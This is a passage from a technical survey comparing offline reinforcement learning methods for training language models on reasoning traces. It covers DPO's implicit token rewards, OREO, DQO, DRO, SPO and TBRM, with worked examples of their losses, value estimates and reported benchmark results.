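Yuan, Li and colleagues make the broadest claim. They show that any loss on summed log-ratios, including one that takes single marked responses instead of pairs, yields a Q-value at every token at no extra cost. Their central identity is

Σ_(i≤t) β log( π(a_i|s_i) / π_ref(a_i|s_i) ) = β log E_ref[ exp(r_θ/β) | first t tokens ]

where r_θ is β times the log-ratio of the finished response. The right side has the same form as the soft value formula. But the identity holds for any two language models with the same possible outputs, trained or not. The quantity inside the average is π/π_ref for the whole response, and averaging it over the reference model's continuations leaves π/π_ref for the first t tokens, because π's own continuations sum to 1. The left side is informative about correctness only if r_θ agrees with the actual marks, up to a constant for each prompt. Whether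 it agrees depends on training, about which the identity implies nothing.

### The reply: enough comparisons pin it down

Defenders of the view reasonably answer that if training gets the total right for every response to a prompt, up to a shared constant, it must also get every token right. In the two-step example, comparisons among the four traces show that the two right ones score 1 more than the two wrong ones. Multiplying the reference probability of each right trace by e, then rescaling all four to sum to 1, gives the optimal probabilities in the earlier table. Adding the probabilities of the two traces that start with the good opening gives that opening's optimal probability, and so its log-ratio of 0.245, although openings were never scored by themselves. The bad opening's log-ratio of −0.325 follows in the same way.

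*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) turns this answer into a theorem and bounds the number of comparisons DPO needs. The theorem assumes that the data cover the relevant trajectories well and that the model can express the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also hold that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the coverage assumption. They argue that many ways of dividing reward among tokens fit the same outcomes.

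Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, challenge the other assumption, which is that the policy is a table with a free entry for every prompt and response. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. When the network cannot express the true reward, DPO settles on the closest reward the network can express, where closeness depends more on the pairs that labellers compared more often.

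Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The starting policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. With β = 1, DPO raises θ to about 1, where the log-odds of A over C equal their difference in reward. The probabilities are then about 67%, 9% and 24%. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning on the same policy with the true reward would lower θ instead. More data in the same proportions would not help, and poor coverage is not the cause, since the starting policy produces all three responses equally often.

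A language model is far more flexible than this, so the example proves that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra variable to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. It beat DPO in all twelve comparisons across three models and two benchmarks. We would expect this if the mismatch matters in practice, but the extra variables might help for some other reason. The benchmarks measured the choice of whole answers, so they don't show whether token credit improved.

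### The edited-summary test

To see whether DPO assigns credit in practice, Rafailov and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted errors into a correct summary and coloured each token by its β log-ratio. In the main example, the poster had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The edited summary changed this to an offer of "250k" for a "management position". The model gave both errors low scores and left the other tokens' scores about the same. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a promising sign that the model can combine credit from different training examples. Two more examples, with an invented "busted knee" and a misplaced "iPhone", showed the same pattern.

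The evidence is a handful of coloured texts, and Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative. The task was also summarisation, not reasoning. A reader can catch a false salary by checking it against the post, but catching a bad step in a proof may require working out what follows from it. The low log-ratio on "250k" could also arise if the model had only become more confident, giving likely tokens more probability and unlikely ones less, and the experiment has no control for this. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains models to write out their reasoning before a database query, nonetheless cites the result as evidence that DPO can direct reward to key tokens "to some extent".

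Later inspections of DPO's token rewards have been less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of responses in which the rewards are nearly uniform. They dip at some plainly wrong tokens, such as a mistaken "13", but don't reflect the subtler differences between the two responses. This is again a single example, chosen to show the advantage of a rival method. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards through a training run and found only limited overlap between the top fifth of tokens by reward at earlier checkpoints and the top fifth at the end, so which tokens appear important depends partly on the checkpoint.

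The log-ratio may be part of the problem. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) argues that it ties the reward to the generation probability, and a poorly trained policy may assign high probability to a bad token. Dividing by the reference model's probability can also produce outliers when that probability is small. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1% gives a log-ratio of 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 90% gives only 0.59.

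Log-ratio rewards are also sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained log-ratio rewards and separate reward heads on the same preferences with six language models. The log-ratio rewards ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the separate heads did, because raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded equivalent unchanged or even lower it. A true Q-function would give two phrasings of the same step nearly the same value. However, when tested on mathematics and code, the log-ratio rewards did as well as the separate heads or better. These scores were for complete responses, so they are only indirect evidence about steps.

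### Why preferred responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the preferred response's probability drops from 10% to 5% while the rejected one's drops from 10% to 0.5%. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, and the 14.5 percentage points of lost probability go to other responses.

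Rafailov and colleagues argue that such a fall is to be expected. Averaged over responses from the reference model, β times the log-ratio equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the two-step example at β = 1, the average is 0.5 × 0.380 − 0.5 × 0.620 = −0.120. The right traces still become more likely in that example, so the identity alone does not explain why preferred responses would become less likely. It does explain this when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended in 2023 when the model that wrote the data is unavailable. The preferred responses are then typical output of the reference model, so their average log-ratio must fall. On the Reddit summaries, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell when training began with fine-tuning.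 Without fine-tuning there was no clear trend, and the log-ratios of preferred responses stayed above zero.

Fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, though. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and the probability of the preferred answer still collapsed, even in base models with no prior fine-tuning. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 in the most extreme case, and other spellings of "yes" took its place, which is harmless. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

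Their explanation is geometric. A model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, and DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards some third token. The same happens with longer responses whose internal states are similar. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop. A right and a wrong solution to the same problem can differ by a single sign, so pairs built from stored traces may be especially vulnerable.

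Interactions between training examples may add to the effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other. But it also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, and the paper suggests that in a large dataset such spillover could push preferred responses down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses also lose probability on held-out prompts. In the main experiment of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which tightens the penalty on a response as its probability drops, reduced that figure to 4.21%.

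For right-or-wrong rewards, the fall in likelihood can also be used to test whether DPO has learned the task's own Q-function. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratios of a correct trace add up to (1 − V(prompt))/β. V(prompt) is at most 1, the largest possible reward, so for every β the sum is at least zero and the optimal policy makes no correct trace less likely than the reference model did. If DPO has made many of the stored correct solutions less likely, its log-ratios are the advantages of some other reward. A developer can check for this by running the DPO and reference models once over those solutions. The test doesn't work for human preferences, because the better of two summaries may still be worse than what the reference model usually writes, in which case the optimal policy would make it less likely.

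## The view that a value function must be learned separately

DPO compares only whole responses and never estimates the value of the prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs a second network, trained alongside the policy, that predicts the soft value at every token. They released their method, OREO (Offline REasoning Optimization), in December 2024 and published it in the Findings of ACL 2025. Ji and colleagues had released a closely related method, Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), in October 2024.

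### The case against DPO

One of Wang and colleagues' two objections to DPO is that it needs paired preference data. They accept the Bradley–Terry model for general dialogue, where preferences are the only evidence of reward. But a script can check the answer to a reasoning problem, and they see no point in converting the resulting scores into comparisons.

In their own experiments, they needed no new solutions to make pairs, since they could draw up to six right–wrong pairs per problem from the stored ones. Pairing excludes problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong. DQO and OREO can train on these problems too, but doing so doesn't push the policy to change, since an unchanged policy can already satisfy the soft Bellman equation on them. These problems do train the value network to recognise easy and hard problems, which may help on similar ones.

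The other objection is about credit. Write ℓ_i for the log-ratio of token i. DPO uses the soft Bellman equation only after summing it over a whole response. OREO uses the sum from every token to the end:

V(s_t) = R − β Σ_(i≥t) ℓ_i

Subtracting the equation for token t+1 from the equation for token t recovers the one-token soft Bellman equation, so no information is lost. A 300-token trace therefore gives 300 conditions, while DPO's sum gives only one. Wang and colleagues say that dropping the other 299 leaves DPO with "no credit assignment".

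That is too strong if data are unlimited, because correct totals for all responses also fix every token's log-ratio. With limited data, the extra conditions may help less than they seem to, since each adds a new unknown, V(s_t). If no other stored trace passes through s_t and V can take any value there, V(s_t) can equal the right-hand side whatever the policy is, so the condition does not constrain the policy. The extra conditions matter only because a neural network can't set its value at each state independently. It tends to give similar values to similar partial solutions, including ones from other traces and other problems, so the argument for a learned value depends on how well the value network generalises.

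### OREO's two losses

For a trace of T tokens, the value network with parameters φ minimises

L_V(φ) = (1/T) Σ_t ( V_φ(s_t) − R + β Σ_(i≥t) ℓ_i )²

This loss holds the policy fixed, so minimizing it is ordinary regression. The target for each partial trace is the final mark minus β times the remaining log-ratios. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model and every log-ratio is 0. If the reference model wrote the traces, the network starts by learning that model's plain success rates. The targets then move as the policy changes. In the two-step example at β = 1, the average target after the good opening rises from 0.8 to the soft value of 0.865 as the policy becomes optimal.

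This regression also avoids the bias that random transitions cause in PCL, because OREO's residual extends to the end of the trace, where the value is 0, so it contains only one value estimate. In the earlier example of a random search result, OREO's value network would converge to the true values.

The policy loss is

L_π(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t ( V_φ(s_t) − R + β ℓ_t + sg[ β Σ_(i>t) ℓ_i ] )² + α L_KL

Here sg stands for stop-gradient. The expression inside it keeps its current numerical value, but differentiation treats it as a constant. To see why that matters, write δ_t for the residual at token t:

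δ_t = R − V_φ(s_t) − β Σ_(i≥t) ℓ_i

Without the stop-gradient, the log-ratio of token k would appear in the residual of every token up to and including k, and the gradient on that token would be proportional to δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_k. In a 300-token trace, the first token would receive one residual and the last token the sum of 300. The stop-gradient leaves each token with only its own residual, so, as Wang and colleagues say, every step has the same scale in the gradient. It doesn't change the solution, because a policy and value that make all the residuals zero without the stop-gradient also do so with it.

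### The added KL term

L_KL is the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution to the policy's, averaged over the states in the trace. It covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the squared residual directly involves only the tokens in the trace. Wang and colleagues add it to stabilise training and set α to 0.01.

This is a second charge for something β already penalises, and it is heavier than 0.01 suggests. The squared residual contains the log-ratio multiplied by β = 0.03, so squaring multiplies it by only 0.0009. For tokens sampled from the reference model and small departures from it, minimising the two terms together has the same effect as raising the penalty strength from β to

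β + α/(2β) = 0.03 + 0.01/0.06 ≈ 0.197

If the reference model assigns two tokens equal probability and the values after them differ by 0.1, the squared residual alone would give the better token a probability of 0.966 at β = 0.03. Adding the KL term lowers this to 0.63. If the values differ by 1, the KL term has almost no effect, because the divergence for a choice between two equally likely tokens can't exceed log 2. The term therefore mainly damps the small differences between tokens that make up fine-grained credit assignment. It may add stability, but the resulting policy no longer solves the soft Bellman equation at that β.

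### Three sizes of action

The loss above treats each token as an action. In step-level OREO, an action is a whole reasoning step, whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so all the tokens in a step share one residual. Wang and colleagues end a step at each line break in GSM8K solutions and at each line break or full stop in MATH solutions. In response-level OREO, the policy loss keeps only the residual at the prompt:

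( V_φ(s_0) − R + β Σ_(i≥0) ℓ_i )² + α L_KL

Every token in the response then gets the same multiplier. This version assigns credit as DPO does, but without needing preference pairs. It is a useful but imperfect control, because the losses have different scales and Wang and colleagues therefore chose α separately, using 0.1 for steps and 0.3 for responses. Response-level training scored lower than token-level training on GSM8K but matched it on MATH.

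For the token-level method, they used a batch size of 128 and a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DPO. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for one pass over the data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter one for two passes, using a dataset with at most four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem. To save computation, they trained the larger model's value network, or critic, with LoRA, which freezes a network's weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. The matrices had rank 64, and the critic's learning rate was 10⁻⁴.

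### DQO's route from soft actor-critic

Ji and colleagues start from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that in its original form trains a policy, a Q-network and a value network. In the convention for Q used here, the value and Q losses for one stored token are

L_V = ( V(s) − Q(s,a) + β ℓ )²

L_Q = ( Q(s,a) − r − V(s′) )²

A Q-network the size of a language model is expensive, so they eliminate it with two substitutions. In the value loss, they replace Q(s,a) by r + V(s′), which is what it equals when the next state is certain. In the Q loss, they replace it by V(s) + βℓ, which is what it equals when the policy is optimal. Both losses turn into

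( V(s) − V(s′) − r + β ℓ )²

This loss is the squared residual of the soft Bellman equation, which is the same as PCL with a rollout length of 1. One copy of the loss trains the value network and the other trains the policy. The "Q-function" in DQO's name is the sum of the value network's output and the policy's scaled log-probability, so the language model is also part of the Q-function, as it is in DPO.

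### λ-returns

A one-token target depends on V(s′), which is nearly arbitrary early in training. Ji and colleagues therefore replace it with a λ-return, a standard way of mixing targets of different lengths. The n-step return from a state is

G_n(s_t) = V(s_(t+n)) + Σ ( r − β ℓ )

with the sum over the next n tokens. The λ-return gives G_1 a weight of 1 − λ, G_2 a weight of λ(1 − λ), and so on, with each weight λ times the one before. The return that runs to the end of the trace gets all the weight left over. (The formula that Ji and colleagues print omits this leftover share, so for λ below 1 its weights add up to less than 1.) The returns come from copies of the networks through which no gradient passes.

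When the policy still equals the reference model and V(good) = 0.8, the trace with a good opening and a wrong finish gives the starting state a one-step target of 0.8, because the trace has reached a promising position, and a whole-trace target of 0, because the answer was wrong. With λ = 0.95, the combined target is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.04.

Over two steps, λ = 0.95 is almost the same as λ = 1, but over a long solution it is very different. For a state 100 tokens from the end, the whole-trace return has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, and nearly everything else depends on the value network's estimates at later tokens. Ji and colleagues got their best results with λ = 1, which removes the next state's value from the loss.

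### Truncated importance weights

For a fixed policy, the value loss settles on an average over the stored traces. The soft value of that policy is an average over the traces it would write itself. The two differ once the policy has moved away from the model that wrote the data. Ji and colleagues correct for this by multiplying both losses for a trace τ by

w(τ) = min( π(τ)/π_ref(τ), e )

where π(τ) is the probability of the complete response and no gradient passes through w. The cap at e prevents a handful of traces from dominating. It takes effect once a trace's log-ratios add up to 1, which a 300-token response reaches with an average of 0.0033 per token.

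PCL has no such weights. At an exact solution this makes no difference, because a residual of zero stays zero under any weight, but before then the weights change which errors training corrects. A wrong trace whose log-ratios sum to −5 has a weight of only 0.7%. As the policy learns to avoid wrong traces, they therefore stop having much effect on DQO's training long before their log-ratios sum to about −33, the total that the soft Bellman equation requires at β = 0.03. This may be a benefit, since making an already unlikely mistake even less likely hardly changes what the model writes. In an ablation, Ji and colleagues found that removing the weights from the policy loss lowered accuracy.

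### When the two methods coincide

At λ = 1, DQO's target for the next state is R − β Σ_(i>t) ℓ_i, with no gradient passing through it. Put that into DQO's policy loss, and the result is

( V_φ(s_t) − R + β ℓ_t + sg[ β Σ_(i>t) ℓ_i ] )²

which is OREO's policy loss without the KL term. The value losses match as well. So the two methods coincide, up to how they average over tokens, when DQO has λ = 1 and importance weights of 1 and OREO has α = 0 and keeps its stop-gradient.

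In an appendix to the preprint, Wang and colleagues say that the methods agree when DQO drops the weights and λ-returns and OREO drops the KL term and the stop-gradient. The printed formulas would still differ after these changes, because DQO's residual would cover a single token while OREO's would extend to the end of the trace. The same policy and value make both residuals zero, but the gradients differ before the residuals reach zero.

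The same appendix reports lower accuracy for a reproduction of DQO than for OREO on the same data. The losses are so similar that the gap must come from the KL term, the importance weights or tuning. Both methods use learned values, so the gap isn't evidence about them.

### DRO: the whole response as one action

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, had already trained a policy and a value together, but with the whole response as a single action. Their setting was user feedback, where each prompt typically has one response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Here the objection to pairs has real force, because there is no second response to compare. The method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), minimises

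½ ( R − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

for a prompt x and response y. Ji and colleagues point out that DQO's one-step losses reduce to this when a trace has only one action, and Wang and colleagues note that response-level OREO is nearly the same, apart from its KL term.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and value minimise the loss, and that they are the only pair that does if the responses that can appear in the dataset are exactly those the reference model could write. Their proof is the one-step case of the converse theorem. A developer can therefore train π and V as two separate networks without enforcing the formula that relates them.

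An offline method can't treat the value as optional. Online algorithms often subtract a value from the reward just to reduce noise. Any number that depends only on the prompt would do, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This gradient doesn't average to zero over stored responses, so a wrong value pushes the policy in a wrong direction.

For example, let β = 1, and suppose the reference model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The soft values are 0.935 and 0.159, so a right answer should have a log-ratio of 0.065 on the easy problem and 0.841 on the hard one. With a shared value of 0.547, the target would be 0.453 for both. No policy could meet both this target and the corresponding target for wrong answers, because the probabilities for the easy problem would add up to 1.47.

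Richemond and colleagues bound the damage from a value that is fixed but wrong. For any response, the log of the trained policy's probability over the optimal one is at most

(2/β) × max_y | (V^π(x) − V(x)) (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |

in size. Here μ is the model that wrote the data and V^π is the value that best fits the trained policy. If the policy still matches the data, the second bracket is zero and the value error does no harm. If some response has become twice as likely as in the data and none has changed by more than that, the bracket is at most 1 in size. At β = 0.03, an error of 0.01 in the value can then put probabilities off by a factor of almost 2. This supports learning the value carefully, but it is also a warning about relying on a learned value when β is small.

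Their experiments give the most direct evidence that the value should have its own network. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of scored responses to general instructions. Another language model, PaLM 2, compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The trained model won 76.6% of the comparisons with two networks, 72.1% with two networks but only one value for each training batch, and 55.5% when the policy's logits doubled as value outputs. The weak single-network result may be partly due to the arbitrary overall level of a pretrained model's logits, which Clavier and colleagues later identified as a problem. The result doesn't rule out every way of getting a value from the policy, and the experiments tested instruction following rather than multi-step reasoning.

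### Process scores in DQO

According to Ji and colleagues, treating the response as one action has another drawback. Some graders score individual steps, and a method like DRO has to add these scores together, which loses their positions. In DQO, a step's score is a reward r(s,a) at the token where the step ends, and the soft Bellman equation applies without change.

To test this, they scored their stored solutions. They split each wrong solution into n segments, removed the last one and had the model generate 20 completions of what remained. If at least one completion was correct, they judged the remaining segments sound and gave each a reward of 1/n. Otherwise they removed another segment and tried again. Every segment of a correct solution received the reward. They then combined these scores with the outcome rewards.

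Requiring one success in 20 attempts is a lenient test, since a partial solution from which the model recovers only 5% of the time passes it 64% of the time. The scores also change what the model is trained to do, because they are not potential-based shaping. For example, a five-segment solution that first goes wrong in the fourth segment receives 0.6, while one that goes wrong in the first receives 0. But if the scores are added to the outcome reward, every correct solution still receives 2 and every wrong one receives less than 1. At β = 0.03 the optimal policy therefore hardly changes, and any benefit would have to come from easier learning.

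The benefit of process scores was small. When Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, always wrote its most likely next token, accuracy rose from 64.51% to 65.04% on GSM8K and from 24.90% to 25.22% on MATH. These gains, 7 more problems out of 1,319 and 16 more out of 5,000, are within sampling error. With random sampling, accuracy rose by 0.55 points on GSM8K and fell by 0.14 on MATH. The results mainly show that DQO can accept process scores, though Ji and colleagues take them as a sign that the scores can improve DQO further. The scores also required a lot of computation. Gemma's MATH store contained about 122,000 wrong solutions, so even one round of tests on each takes 2.4 million completions.

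### Estimating advantages before training the policy

OREO and DQO train a policy network and a value network whose targets depend on each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, avoid this mutual dependence with Direct Advantage Policy Optimization. They first train a critic on 16 completions from each step to predict how often the reference model succeeds from each partial solution, and then keep the critic fixed. For several candidate next steps, they compute the advantage A, which is the predicted success rate after the step minus the average over the candidates. They then train the policy to make each step's log-ratio equal A/β.

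The targets no longer move, but they differ from the soft Bellman targets because A is a difference in plain success rates under the reference model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities built from these log-ratios generally add up to more than 1, so the policy can't match them all. They prove that, with exact advantages and data that cover every step, the new policy beats the reference model unless that model was already optimal, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality. In the two-step example at β = 0.1, the advantages of the two openings are 0.3 and −0.3. The loss then gives the good opening a probability of about 0.976, compared with 0.800 at the soft optimum. The method overshoots because it doesn't account for the improved policy also finishing better after a bad opening.

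Estimating values from sampled completions also takes far more data than a fixed set of marked traces provides. For each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, Liu and colleagues generated 128 solutions, kept six, and sampled 16 completions from every step of those six. If solutions average ten steps, that comes to 7.2 million completions, and they list the computation required among the method's limitations. VinePPO, an online method that *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes, uses sampled completions in place of a value network throughout training. OREO and DQO need only the one continuation that each stored trace already contains.

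### What the second network costs

Training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For a policy of 7 billion parameters, that is roughly 112 gigabytes, excluding activations. Fully training a value network of the same size doubles this. Training the value network with LoRA removes most of the increase, because the optimiser then tracks only the small added matrices. If the value network starts from the reference model, the two could share one set of frozen weights.

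The reference model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory. For DPO, DRO and DQO, a developer can avoid keeping it loaded during training by computing its log-probabilities on the stored tokens once beforehand. OREO's KL term makes this harder because it requires the reference model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position.

Ji and colleagues report training times on eight A100 GPUs:

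| Method | Gemma and Qwen2 | Qwen2.5-QwQ (longer solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct traces | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| DPO | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| DRO | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| DQO | 8 hours | 12 hours |

DQO took between 1.5 and 2 times as long as DPO. The value network does not account for all of the extra time, since DRO also has one and was faster, and DPO made a single pass over its data while DRO and DQO could make up to five. The extra time is modest compared with that needed to generate the millions of completions that sampled values require. The value network also remains available after training, when Wang and colleagues use it to guide search.

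Researchers who train online face the same choice and haven't settled it. GRPO, a widely used online algorithm, has no value network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same score, based on how the response did relative to its group. *OPPO* (2026) objects that a constant score spreads the randomness of the outcome over all tokens, even though only some of them caused it. *TPPO* (2026) keeps a learned value for credit assignment, but also describes a rival, SPPO, that returns to treating the response as one action because token-level credit in PPO can be unstable.

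For fixed traces, there is a way to drop the second network without sampling anything. Richemond and colleagues show that once V(x) takes its best value for the current policy, DRO's loss becomes half the variance, over responses to the same prompt, of

R − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The variance objective contains no value term. Estimating a variance takes at least two responses per prompt, which user feedback rarely provides, so the policy-only version used the variance across different prompts in a batch instead. A store of sampled solutions can provide enough responses per prompt. Ji and colleagues, for example, had 20 for each problem. A developer with such a store can estimate the value of the prompt from the policy's own log-ratios and the solutions' marks, and needs a separate network only for values partway through a solution.

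## The view that the value can be read off the policy

The variance form of DRO does away with the value network at the prompt. Cohen and colleagues do without one at every later token as well, because the policy's own log-ratios can supply those values. Their method, Soft Policy Optimization (SPO), appeared in March 2025. It starts from one estimate per problem, V̂(s_0), of the soft value of the prompt, and adds up log-ratios from there:

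V_π(s_t) = V̂(s_0) + β Σ_(i<t) ℓ_i

In the two-step example at β = 1, the prompt has a soft value of 0.620, and the optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.245 for the good opening and −0.325 for the bad one. Adding each log-ratio to the prompt's value gives 0.865 and 0.295, which equal the soft values computed earlier from the success probabilities.

### Consistency by construction

PCL, OREO and DQO all have to train a policy and a value until they agree. In SPO they cannot disagree. For any token before the last, the definition says that V_π(s_(t+1)) = V_π(s_t) + βℓ_t, which is the soft Bellman equation with no reward. Adding it up over a stretch of tokens gives path consistency. The log-sum-exp form also holds at every state:

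β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( V_π(s)/β + log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) ) = V_π(s) + β log Σ_a π(a|s) = V_π(s)

The last step relies only on the policy's probabilities summing to 1. Unified PCL also uses a single network, but its values come from the overall level of the scores at each state, so training still has to make the values of neighbouring states consistent.

None of this requires a good policy. Before training, every log-ratio is 0, and the implied value in the example stays at 0.620 after the good and the bad opening alike. The model learns about right and wrong answers only at the last token, where the running total should equal the reward:

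V̂(s_0) + β Σ_i ℓ_i = R

If this holds for every possible trace, all the values in between are correct too, by the same backward argument used to prove the converse theorem. The reward is now the only condition left, but it must still be met on every possible trace, not just the stored ones.

### The same loss from the model's logits

Yuan and colleagues arrive at nearly the same loss from soft Q-learning. Their Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), published at NeurIPS 2025, treats the model's logits as Q-values, in the convention that includes log π_ref and divides everything by β. The residual at one token is then

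δ_t = logit(s_t,a_t) − r_t/β − log π_ref(a_t|s_t) − U(s_(t+1))

where U(s) = log Σ_a exp(logit(s,a)) is the log-normaliser of the logits and plays the part of V/β. A token's log-probability is its logit minus U(s_t). Substituting for the logit gives

δ_t = U(s_t) − U(s_(t+1)) + ℓ_t − r_t/β

and adding up over the whole trace, with U equal to 0 once the text is finished, gives

Σ_t δ_t = U(s_0) + Σ_t ℓ_t − R/β

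TBRM squares this sum. The sum times β equals SPO's final error, except that βU(s_0) replaces the sampled estimate of the prompt's value. A per-token method would square each δ_t and then add. Adding before squaring lets errors at different tokens cancel and removes every logit level except the prompt's. This avoids much of the trouble that Clavier and colleagues found with the arbitrary levels of pretrained logits.

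Yuan and colleagues did not compare the two versions experimentally. They argue that minimising a per-token residual may be impossible when the only reward comes at the end. That claim is too strong, because OREO and DQO give every earlier token a reward of 0. The paper's better argument is that small per-token residuals are sufficient for a good policy but not necessary.

They use a constructed example to compare letting the prompt's value change along with the policy against freezing it at its previous estimate during each policy update. There is one right answer and one wrong one, β is 0.1, and the model can express only two sets of scores: 0 for both answers, or 10 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Suppose it starts with equal scores. In units of 1/β, the frozen value is log 2, and the squared errors over the two answers total 100 for keeping the equal scores and about 173 for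 switching to the correct ones, so the model never switches. If the value changes along with the policy, the correct scores have an error of 0. A real network could reach the correct scores gradually, so the example proves only that freezing can be harmful.

### Where the prompt's value comes from

If the value for the prompt is wrong, no policy can meet the targets it sets, so each of these methods depends on how it gets that value. Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 solutions to each training problem from the reference model, counted the correct ones and used the count to compute the soft value. For the MATH training problems, this would take 6 million completions, nearly as many as Direct Advantage Policy Optimization would need for values at every step.

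Even 800 samples are too few to estimate the value for hard problems. SPO's main runs used a β of about 0.087, at which e^(1/β) is about 100,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, there is a two-in-three chance that all 800 samples fail, which makes the estimated value 0. A correct human solution to that problem would then get a target of 100,000 times its original probability, whereas the optimal policy would make it only about 1,960 times as likely. Ten stored reference-model solutions per problem give a tolerable estimate when the model's success rate is in the middle range. If five of the ten are right, the estimate of log p is uncertain by about 0.3. If none are right, the estimated value is again 0, and this happens much more often than with 800 samples.

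Leaving out the prompt value altogether seems to be worse. Yuan, Li and colleagues trained summed log-ratios directly on correctness labels, without a prompt value, and found that the resulting models were poor policies. Cohen and colleagues think the missing value is the likely reason. Their own version of that loss, which subtracts V̂(s_0) from the target, improved the policy.

TBRM takes the value from the logits at the prompt and needs no extra samples. But its β is 0.002, so dividing a reward of 1 by β gives 500. For any problem that the reference model can sometimes solve, an exact solution would require U(s_0) to be close to 500 and a wrong trace's log-ratios to sum to about −500. Pretrained logits normally put U(s_0) far below 500, so early in training the residual is huge for right traces and small for wrong ones, and the update is close to imitating correct answers. The downward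 push on wrong traces gets stronger only as U(s_0) rises. The 760 training steps in the TBRM experiments seem unlikely to have come close to satisfying the equation, so the method's practical success is weak evidence about whether the values it implies are accurate.

### Code contests, and what measured values add

Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write Python programs for the problems in CodeContests, where a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test, including hidden ones. They ran SPO either on fresh samples alone or on an equal mix of fresh and stored solutions. They stored only correct solutions, which came from the reference model, earlier SPO and PPO runs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and human programmers. All the wrong solutions SPO learned from were therefore fresh, and no run used stored traces alone.

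On test problems from the CodeContests and TACO benchmarks, PPO got 8.4% of single attempts right, compared with 6.3% for the mixed SPO run and 6.0% for the fresh one. SPO did better on pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, and the mixed run did best. SPO's pass@10 rose throughout training, while PPO's declined somewhat because PPO soon settled on one solution per problem. This is consistent with SPO's loss, whose optimum keeps the reference model's variety.

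Still, at this β the optimal policy would solve a problem on 99.9% of attempts if the reference model solves it on 1%. The trained policy's single-attempt score of 6.3% suggests that it was far from optimal on unseen problems, unless the reference model had almost no chance of solving most of them.

SPO also took less time to run. It gained nothing from frequent updates to the copy of the model that generates new samples, so Cohen and colleagues updated that copy every ten batches, whereas PPO needed an update after every batch. They report an 85% speedup in elapsed time.

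Some shorter runs compared versions of the loss. The squared error improved faster than the two forms of cross-entropy they tried, although the long runs had used cross-entropy. They also tried giving each partial trace its own target, R − β Σ_(i≥t) ℓ_i, with no gradient passing through it. OREO trains its value network on the same target, and there the error can differ from token to token. In SPO it cannot. The running total minus this target is

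V̂(s_0) + β Σ_i ℓ_i − R

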